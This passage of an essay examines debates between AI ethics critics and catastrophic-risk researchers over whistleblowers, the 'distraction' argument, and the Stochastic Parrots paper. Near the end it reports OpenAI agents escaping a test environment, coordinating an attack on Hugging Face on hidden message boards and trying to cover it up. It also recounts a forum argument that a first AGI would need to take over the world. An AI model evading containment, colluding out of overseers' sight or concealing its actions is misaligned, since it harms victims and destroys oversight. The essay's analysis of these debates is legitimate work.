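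Whittaker objected most strongly to the word "existential". She said AI was already threatening the lives and livelihoods of Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that these harms were existential for them. She took Hinton's remark as an admission that the harms were not existential for a rich man like him. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her argument that waiting for a threat to the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

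Hinton was using the word differently from her, to refer to the survival of the species. But he had compared how serious the concerns were, and seriousness depends on the probability of a harm as well as its size. A harm that is certain to ruin thousands of lives may well deserve attention before one that would kill everybody but almost certainly won't happen.

Whittaker thought Hinton's scenario was "largely kind of made up". She saw no evidence that large models had a "spark of consciousness" and pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument does not require a system to be conscious, so her point about consciousness does not answer it. Her point about the servers is better, but it works only if people notice the danger in time and agree to act.

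She claimed that women, particularly women of colour, had spoken out earlier and more specifically than Hinton, and had suffered for it. She did not treat his exit as vindication about Google or the danger. Her evidence against the company came from her own case and those of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and she thought Hinton was afraid of the wrong thing.

Others did claim vindication about the danger. People of Color in Tech's *AI ‘Godfather’ Warns Of Better Form Of Intelligence As He Quits Google* (2023) described Hinton as echoing Gebru, and its headline ended "But Black Women Said It First", which was true of only some of his worries.

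### After the OpenAI exits

At the end of May 2023, Hinton and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), was milder than Whittaker's. It accepted that governments should take precautions against dangers that had not yet appeared. It also called for more influence for groups missing from the "AI power list" of signatories. Many of these groups had warned about AI's effects on society for years but had received less attention.

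The resignations from OpenAI in 2024 gave the ethics camp a stronger case that it had been right about the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees had risked losing their savings if they would not promise to keep quiet. That June, the "right to warn" letter asked AI companies to let employees criticise them safely, which Whittaker had said everything else depended on. Hinton, whom she had faulted for not supporting Google's critics, endorsed the letter.

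The ethics camp was no longer united against talk of extinction when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. In April, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell whom Google dismissed) told El País that the "dramatic idea of existential threats" took attention from more important things. At about the same time, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, changed his mind. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a comment in which he wrote that he had been wrong to call existential risk a distraction, as he had done in talks for more than a year. Neither Mitchell nor Narayanan was responding to a resignation.

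### "Yet another 'whistleblower'"

Within ten days of Jacob Coxon's posts in September 2026, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, both veterans of the earlier disputes at Google, published a reading list for people frightened by the news. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) blamed the alarm on "yet another 'whistleblower'", presumably Coxon, whom it did not name, or on odd political alliances. It complained that policymakers who should know better were falling for "what is ultimately the narrative of Big Tech".

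The reading list starts with Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls people who fear AI and people who promote it "two sides of the same coin". It says both groups believe that AI is inevitable, will act on its own and will be enormously powerful. This only partly fits Coxon, who expected AI to become that powerful but can't have considered it inevitable, since he thought a ban might be necessary.

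Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue", also on the list, disputes that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment" that summer. OpenAI had announced the break-in at Hugging Face, so the argument is probably more about who was responsible than about what happened. If a model escaped, the incident is a warning about future systems, but if a company let its software attack another company, it is a present harm of a kind the law already has ways of dealing with.

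Gebru made a similar point about the law on the news programme Democracy Now! on 1 October, shortly after winning the Right Livelihood Award. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said technology leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She accused them of lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". However, the Hugging Face attack suggests that a system can be both faulty and powerful.

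WIRED had also interviewed Timnit Gebru, and its headline quoted her as saying that talk of doom is "Meant to Distract Us". That is a claim about intention, which is harder to prove than a claim about effects. She came closer to explaining the claim in November, in the podcast *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. She thought billionaires worried about AI because they were too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them.

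Gebru said on the podcast that such warnings contain a "coded message" that "the good guys" will create a utopia if they control AI, and that there will be an apocalypse if anyone stops them. Her description closely resembles Coxon's account of Anthropic. He wrote that its staff were racing because they thought no rival would be as responsible. She could have cited him as an inside witness, but when the podcast opened with a discussion of how AI came to dominate the news, she talked about billionaires and did not mention the people who had resigned.

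The columnist Natasha Lennard went further in treating the employees and their bosses as one group. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) quoted a warning from "one senior employee at Anthropic" that AI might "kill all humans". She did not name this person, and the description fits Evan Hubinger, who stayed, better than Coxon, who was neither senior nor still employed there. She was criticising chief executives, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk, who had called for a slowdown that week. She found it suspicious that they did so just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI.

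Bender, Hanna, Gebru and Lennard claimed neither kind of vindication in these responses. All four criticized AI companies severely, but not on the basis of Coxon's exit. Anthropic's conduct may be one reason. Nobody there had ordered Coxon to retract anything, and his senior colleagues agreed with him in public. It would also have been awkward to present Coxon as truthful about his employer while rejecting his main message, though a person can be right about one and wrong about the other.

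Several other writers agreed with Lennard. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", and Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) described the threat as a way to misdirect "both opposition and regulation". But the political left was divided. On the same day as Lennard's column, the left-wing magazine The Nation published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which responded to recent reports of AI's destructive power by telling readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Futrelle saw no conflict between fearing the technology and wanting to control the companies.

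### The distraction argument

Most of these responses rely on the distraction argument. It is at least as old as the summer of 2023, when Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, argued that policy should rest on solid research and aim to stop people using the technology to hurt others. Its supporters rarely set it out in full. Combining what they have written gives a stronger version than any one of them offers:

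1. AI systems and the companies behind them already do serious damage, mostly to people with little power.
2. Legislators, journalists and donors can deal with only a few AI problems at a time.
3. Talk of extinction is useful to AI companies. It makes their products seem immensely powerful, makes their executives seem indispensable to regulators, and directs new rules at future systems instead of the ones on sale.
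4. The companies therefore amplify such talk, whether or not the people who began it are sincere.
5. The time, money and news space it takes up would otherwise have gone to present harms.
6. The evidence that AI could cause extinction is too weak to justify that loss.

People who want to reduce the harm AI does should therefore not help spread warnings of extinction, even sincere ones from employees who resigned.

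This version doesn't require a conspiracy. Lennard called existential risk a "highly convenient" subject for the companies whatever their leaders believe, and by the same reasoning Coxon could be honest and still useful to Anthropic.

The sixth premise matters more than critics usually admit. If the chance of extinction were anywhere near the 10 percent that Hubinger gave, shifting attention towards it would be sensible. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal Nature, who in 2023 contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". The editors were assuming that extinction is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute.

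Alex Turner's career counts against Whittaker's suggestion that people like Hinton fear extinction because present harms do not touch them. Turner gave up his pay over autonomous weapons and surveillance, yet he ranks extinction as a greater concern than autonomous weapons. His case shows that a person can fear extinction without neglecting other harms, though it can't show how governments or newspapers divide their attention.

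Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, disputes the idea that present harms and catastrophic risks are competing problems. She argues that AI able to improve itself would make present harms worse. For example, a government that tracks its critics with today's software could track everyone with a far more capable successor. If so, people who campaign against surveillance have their own reasons to slow the race to build it. Her argument would persuade only people who think such AI is possible, and it leaves open whether the next grant should fund a study of police software or of runaway AI.

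### Whether the companies gain from fear

One version of the charge that AI companies profit from fear is about marketing. An essay in Undark argued that "doomsaying is great marketing" because a product that could end the world must be impressive. The essay added that acting on warnings of extinction would cost the industry little, since it would mean vague white papers, workshops with philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories, while undoing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment would cost far more. This argument was less convincing by 2026, because the people warning of extinction wanted companies to slow down or even stop, which would cost the companies a great deal.

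The other version is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules that govern it written for its own benefit. The Nation had asked why, if AI was so dangerous, Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union when the bloc planned to regulate AI. He also proposed letting only companies that could afford to invest in safety develop AI. Such a rule might cost OpenAI a small part of its budget but keep a start-up out of the market.

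Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question both versions of the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They identify four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from addressing present harms.

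They accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the fear. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because calling an AI system dangerous may make it sound more capable, and tobacco companies gain nothing similar from calling cigarettes deadly.

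Swoboda and colleagues also cite OpenAI's restrictive agreements. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US financial regulator that these agreements stopped employees from warning the authorities about safety. A company that wanted its staff to spread fear would be unlikely to forbid them to talk. This is a good argument against the idea that everyone who warns of extinction is advertising, but OpenAI could still have liked general talk about powerful AI and disliked particular allegations about its own conduct.

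Financial evidence also poses a difficulty for the marketing theory. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving when he did, and Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm. Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted to sell shares to the public and win defence contracts. She also said they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. Both claims could be true of opportunistic companies. But if talk of extinction helps the companies whether they sell shares or postpone the sale, neither decision could count as evidence against the theory.

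Gebru's argument about regulation is stronger. Two days before her Democracy Now! interview, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians have not let fear of the future dominate lawmaking. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. The veto supports Gebru's argument at least as well as theirs, because OpenAI's leaders had warned about catastrophe and then opposed a binding law against it.

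But the catastrophic-safety departures were also about companies avoiding oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo protested against OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, and the "right to warn" letter accused AI companies of having financial reasons to avoid oversight. If the companies have captured regulation by talking about extinction and then accepting only voluntary rules, people like Kokotajlo have lost too.

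### Three experiments on the public

The fifth premise is the easiest to test, at least as it applies to ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

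Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely that was within ten years and how great the impact would be.

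The table shows the effect of the headlines about extinction. An adjusted P value measures how easily chance could have produced a result, after a correction for testing many hypotheses (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance). Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
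| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

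If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harm, their ratings of that harm should have fallen. The only rating that fell was in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its unadjusted P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be surprising. But the June participants were all American, so the experiment can't rule out an effect confined to Britain.

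The evidence for the opposite effect is no better. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that reading about extinction seems to "clearly increase" concern about immediate risks. The February experiment supports that, but the June results are too weak to confirm it.

Participants considered immediate harm more likely than existential harm, and AI more capable of causing it, whatever they had read. Hoes wrote online that people "consistently prioritize current threats", but this goes beyond the ratings, because a person can be sure that AI will produce biased decisions, think extinction improbable, and still want the government to deal with extinction first. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is strange given that existential harm could mean the end of humanity. The scale, which stopped at 10, may have been too short to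 show the difference, or participants may have found extinction hard to take literally.

### Attention in newsrooms, budgets and legislatures

The experiments tested a weaker claim than the one Gebru and Lennard make. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has to choose which ones to discuss. Suppose the members of a Senate committee worry equally about biased hiring software and runaway AI, but have time for only one bill. If they choose runaway AI, job applicants lose out even though the members are as concerned about them as before. An editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget faces the same choice. Reading five headlines once is also very different from seeing weeks of news about Coxon.

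Narayanan distinguished distraction among individuals from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. His main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought had benefited both camps even though they were unwilling to work together. Swoboda and colleagues use the same example. The order addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as more distant dangers. It is fair evidence that one government could attend to both kinds of concern, though Trump revoked it when he returned to office in 2025.

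They treat Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as an exception because it concentrated on existential risk. They consider that focus natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about extinction, so a laboratory with one team to spare has to choose. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check their examples carefully, though most are public acts that anyone can look up.

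The distraction argument holds for funding only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, and most of it probably wouldn't have. There is little sign that the donors who pay for research on extinction would otherwise have supported Gebru's institute, DAIR, whose funders have continued to give. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for AI ethics organisations continued and that public interest in the subject, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew. Jobs may be a bigger problem than grants, because young researchers who could work in either field will notice which has more vacancies. None of these studies counted how many chose one field over the other.

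Figures from Allaham and colleagues suggest that news coverage of extinction risk had not displaced coverage of discrimination by October 2024, but they don't include the period after Coxon's posts.

Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's resignation by promising a bill to pause AI development, which is the sort of response that worries Bender and Hanna. Months before Coxon resigned, they had made fun of a panel Sanders held on "The Existential Threat of AI". But his response would be a distraction only if he gave something up for it, such as a bill on workers' rights or surveillance, and nobody has pointed to one. A pause might also reduce some present harms, since companies that can't develop larger models need fewer new data centres.

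## How the catastrophic-safety camp received the ethics departures

Some people concerned with catastrophic risk took Gebru's side almost at once. On 9 December 2020, a week after Google ended her employment, Jack Clark criticised Sundar Pichai's apologetic memo to Google's staff. Clark was then policy director at OpenAI, Gizmodo noted, and he co-founded Anthropic soon afterwards. According to The Next Web, he wrote on Twitter that Pichai had presented the firing as "something akin to a weather event", when "real people did this, and they're hiding".

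Clark had given feedback on the Stochastic Parrots paper before the dispute, according to Dynamically Typed's *Google AI's ethics crisis*. The paper discussed OpenAI's models as well as Google's, so he had helped with criticism of his own employer's products. He worked for a rival, so he risked less by attacking Google than Gebru's colleagues did.

Later that month, in issue 229 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2020) linked her dismissal to a Reuters report that Google's lawyers and its policy and public relations staff had been softening research papers for months. One paper was about content recommendation software like YouTube's. A draft included a warning about disinformation and "political polarization", but the published version had language about promoting accurate information and fairness. The paper's subtitle was "Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values", so Google had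 also edited work on a subject that alignment researchers study. Clark called the company's attitude absurd and patronising, because people use AI every day and know it has problems.

### An argument for ethics teams

The most detailed response came from a Google employee who worried about AGI. *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss existential risk, on the day Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell. The employee did not think much of the team's research, and valued its work about as much as most everyday work at Google. The employee also ranked AI's energy use low among ethical problems, because AI's benefits might outweigh it and technology might remove the carbon. The post was about what the dismissals meant for anyone who later tried to make AGI safe.

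The argument has seven steps. The numbers are the author's estimates, and each range is meant to contain the true figure with 90 percent probability.

1. AI improves greatly with more computing power (over 99 percent certain).
2. Large organisations, such as Google or the US government, will have more of it than small ones (95 percent).
3. A few large projects will therefore be able to build AGI before many small ones can (1.5 to 10 years before).
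4. Once AGI is cheap enough to build in a garage, somebody will accidentally build one with the wrong goals (a 10 percent chance within 2 years, 50 percent within 10 and about 80 percent within 30).
5. An AGI with the right goals will take longer to build than the first possible AGI of any kind (2 weeks to 5 years longer).
6. When researchers find out how to align AGI, a large company must therefore start using their solution as soon as possible.
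7. An ethics team could get a company to do this faster than any other team could (0.5 to 10 years faster).

Suppose the large projects have a lead of only 1.5 years, and a small group builds a dangerous AGI 2 years after that. A large company then has 3.5 years. If building a safe AGI takes 5 years longer than building an unsafe one, the company loses even if it starts immediately. If it takes 3 years longer, the company can delay its start by only six months, and convincing its managers could take longer than that.

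The author expected managers to resist because a safer system would probably do worse on some measure they cared about. An engineer might ask for two weeks to do a job safely, and a manager might threaten to give it to a colleague who would finish it tomorrow. An ethics team with real authority could overrule such managers across the company. The author gave such a team an over 80 percent chance of pushing through a solution, compared with about 30 percent for any other team.

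This hope assumed that companies would keep their ethics teams, that some members would follow safety research and persuade the rest, and that the ethics team could then persuade other teams. The author thought the dismissals refuted the last assumption, because Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs after trying to influence people outside their team. The dismissals also cast doubt on the first assumption. Google had gone ahead despite nearly three months of bad press, so fear of embarrassment was not protecting the team. Google had seemed the best case, since the author had much less faith in Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook or the American and Chinese governments.

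The author felt "despair" at losing what had seemed the most likely route to a really good future, but listed other possible routes. Alignment might prove easier than expected, governments might set up ethics teams, safety researchers might have private contacts with the leaders of DeepMind or OpenAI, and workers might pressure their employers through groups like the Alphabet Workers Union.

This was vindication about the company, but it also raised the author's estimate of the danger. Gebru's dismissal suggested that a company might ignore a solution even if one existed, which makes catastrophe more likely, though the dismissal revealed nothing new about what AGI might do.

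The author later went too far in claiming that the reasoning would hold even if both dismissals were "completely justified". If Google dismissed Mitchell only for copying files, her case is weak evidence about whether managers listen to ethics researchers. Google's order to withdraw the paper is much better evidence, and the author could have relied on that alone.

### Objections on LessWrong

One commenter thought an ethics team would be useless even if Google respected it. The commenter argued that the first AGI would have to stop anyone from building a dangerous one later, which would amount to taking over the world. Google employees who learned of such a plan would leak it, so the AGI's developers would hide it from the ethics team too. Secrecy would also help them avoid a fight over whose values the system should follow. Developers who didn't realise they were building AGI might just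 tell it to "maximize user engagement with our ads".

The prediction about secrecy looks wrong so far. OpenAI and Anthropic openly say they are trying to build such systems, and Anthropic's senior staff have publicly discussed whether those systems might kill everyone. Whose values to use is still an open question.

A Microsoft employee objected that people in the two fields had different fears. Microsoft's leaders worried that AI would be biased or make mistakes, the employee said, whereas people on LessWrong worried that it would be too good at achieving the wrong objective. The author replied that many mistakes are cases of a system pursuing the wrong objective, and that missing this connection was "perhaps the biggest single problem" in both fields. Another commenter agreed that the skills should overlap, since someone who can prevent an AGI from destroying everything of value ought to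 be able to prevent a credit-scoring program from being racist. But the commenter asked how well researchers like Gebru would get on with safety researchers like Paul Christiano, who later founded an alignment research centre.

The question was fair, because step seven needs an ethics team that knows alignment research, and the author gave no evidence that Google's team did. Later events suggest that this knowledge would not have been enough, since OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on exactly the problem the author had in mind and still struggled to get computing power.

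### The Effective Altruism Forum

*Google's ethics is alarming*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced a video that a member of Tournesol, a project on the ethics of recommendation algorithms, had made about the dismissals. The post called Google's conduct "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance", because competition was pushing companies towards performance and outsiders could not audit them. It complained that even effective altruists were neglecting the matter.

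Several commenters thought the video was unfair to Google. One noted that it left out Google's complaint about missing research, Gebru's advice to colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, and the allegation that Mitchell had shared company correspondence. Another pointed out that Google said Gebru had offered to resign.

A third commenter felt "very conflicted". They wanted Google's researchers to feel free to blow the whistle, but doubted that the founders of the ethics team were right for the job, because one of them had sworn at someone who asked about political violence. Someone else replied that the question was itself somewhat inflammatory, since it suggested that the researcher approved of left-wing mob violence.

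A later post, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, was friendlier. It called the dismissals unfair and a sign of what happens when a few unaccountable companies hold so much technological power. Its author wanted to give Gebru and Mitchell "as much support as possible", even though Gebru had recently tweeted about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit". (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.) One commenter doubted that arguing with Gebru would achieve anything and suggested writing for the people who read her posts.

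### Reasons for silence

Eleven weeks after Gebru's dismissal, the Google employee complained on LessWrong that "still no one has actually written about it". Statements from well-known alignment researchers in those weeks are hard to find. Meredith Whittaker later treated Geoffrey Hinton's silence about Google's critics as tacit approval, but the comments on LessWrong suggest other explanations for silence.

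One reader found the post helpful and didn't understand why people were downvoting it. Another answered that the dismissals had nothing to do with alignment and were "the focus of a current battle in the culture war". A commenter who quoted Google's accusations against Mitchell suggested not discussing the case much further on the site, because doing so might antagonise people interested in AI. Someone else had read the Stochastic Parrots paper, thought it contained everything relevant to governing AI, and decided that following the quarrel would be a waste of attention. The author concluded that people kept quiet because they feared sounding political. A commenter suggested asking those people for their views in private.

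Some of those who stayed silent thought the case was irrelevant to their work, which is a judgement about Gebru's importance, while others cared about it but expected public discussion to do harm. A reader could not tell from their silence which reason they had. Some may have supported Gebru only by signing the open letter, whose signatories included researchers at DeepMind.

### The Google case as a precedent

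People in the ethics camp were the first to use the two dismissals as an argument for new laws. Two weeks after Google dismissed Mitchell, a group of its employees published a letter calling the firings a matter of "urgent public concern". They wanted Congress to better protect AI researchers who blow the whistle, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. Gebru called for the same protection in her interview with Brown, *Ex-Google researcher*. She argued that large companies can block results they dislike because AI research is expensive and they pay for much of it.

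Three years later, the signatories of the "right to warn" letter asked for similar protections, this time from the companies. They need not have drawn on Google's case, since anyone who feared retaliation would want much the same things. By then the catastrophic-safety camp had its own examples. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 commentary on the letter, said of Leopold Aschenbrenner that "it sure sounds like he was fired in retaliation for being a whistleblower". Gebru's supporters had also used the word "retaliation" about her in 2020.

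When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, people on Twitter compared his treatment with Gebru's to make a point about race and sex, as Black Enterprise's *'What If Sam Altman Was A Black Woman'* reported. The comparison is weak evidence of bias because Altman was a chief executive whose staff threatened to leave with him.

Alex Turner hoped to enlist Hinton against Google's Pentagon deal because, he wrote, Hinton had left Google "to be able to speak truth to these exact issues" and had criticised the company in 2025 for reversing its position on military AI.

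In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Gebru's case, which he may not have had in mind, only partly supports his advice. It shows that a company can remove a critic who stays and argues. But Gebru wanted to stay, and she lost access to Google's models and internal discussions when she left.

### Right about Google, wrong about language models?

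A common view is that Gebru was right about how companies treat their critics but wrong about what language models can do. In June 2026, an anonymous reader came close to saying the latter in a discussion of an article titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*. The reader had looked up the Stochastic Parrots paper and found that it anticipated many current arguments, but they were "not sure it's aged especially well".

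The case against "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" rests on its claim that language models join words together without any reference to meaning. Someone who believed this in 2021 had little reason to expect OpenAI to announce an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations by 2026, and even less to expect the attack on Hugging Face. Futrelle reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents planned the attack together on secret message boards they had built, then tried to cover it up. They left tens of thousands of messages describing what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated, thought the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

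A defender of the paper could reply that it described models trained only on text, whereas developers now also train them by rewarding success at tasks such as writing working programs. The agents' behaviour therefore does not refute the narrow claim that text alone can't teach meaning. But if a system can plan a break-in with hundreds of others and hide the evidence without understanding anything, its lack of understanding is no reason to think it harmless. The catastrophic-safety camp cares about what the system does, and the paper was a poor guide to that.

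Emily Bender, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, told Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) that when she and her colleagues were writing the paper, all the big companies already seemed to be betting that they needed only "more and more scale". She had not necessarily expected search engines to use the models so much. Scaling made the models far more capable than the paper gave readers reason to expect.

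The ethics camp answers that most of the paper's warnings never depended on the models being weak. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the researchers who wrote the paper said the dangers remained, according to VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of 'Stochastic Parrots' remain, say researchers*. The ethics camp's answer is right about some of the warnings but too simple about others.

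Data centres are the clearest example of a problem that better models do not solve. A more capable model attracts more users, and its developer needs more data centres to serve them. Better models might help engineers save energy elsewhere, but the data centres would still affect the people who live near them. Undocumented training data also remains a problem, although a capable model could help people search a dataset too big for them to read.

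Greater capability removes some of a model's biased output but makes deliberate discrimination easier. A model that merely copies patterns will repeat the insults in its training text, while a more capable one can recognise them and leave them out. But a model that follows instructions well will also follow an employer's instruction to reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and it can do so for millions of applications.

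The warning about misplaced trust has changed the most. MIT Technology Review (2020) gave the example of a student whose blog of machine-written self-help advice went viral. The fear was that readers would trust fluent text with no understanding behind it. As models make fewer errors, trusting them becomes more reasonable, but people also check less and so miss more of the errors that remain. The Hugging Face attack involved a different kind of misplaced trust. OpenAI relied on a test environment to contain its agents, and they were capable enough to get out. The paper's advice to be careful was still good, although its concern was that people would overestimate the models.

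The attack is also relevant to the old disagreement on LessWrong between the Microsoft employee and the post's author. It was a mistake from OpenAI's side, since the company did not want its agents to attack anyone. But the agents that carried it out were also very good at pursuing an objective nobody had intended, so the author was right that the two concerns can be the same.

The post's author and the ethics camp also came close to agreeing about who would control AI. The author cared little about the energy used so far, but feared that if AI kept improving by using more computing power, only those "willing to impose substantial costs on the commons" could build what they wanted. According to the June 2026 article, the Stochastic Parrots paper gave a similar warning, that language models would concentrate linguistic and cultural power in the few companies able to afford them. The article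 also said Google cared about this warning most, but there is no public evidence for that claim. More capable models make such power more valuable, so the warning has become more serious, even though the paper underestimated how capable models would become.
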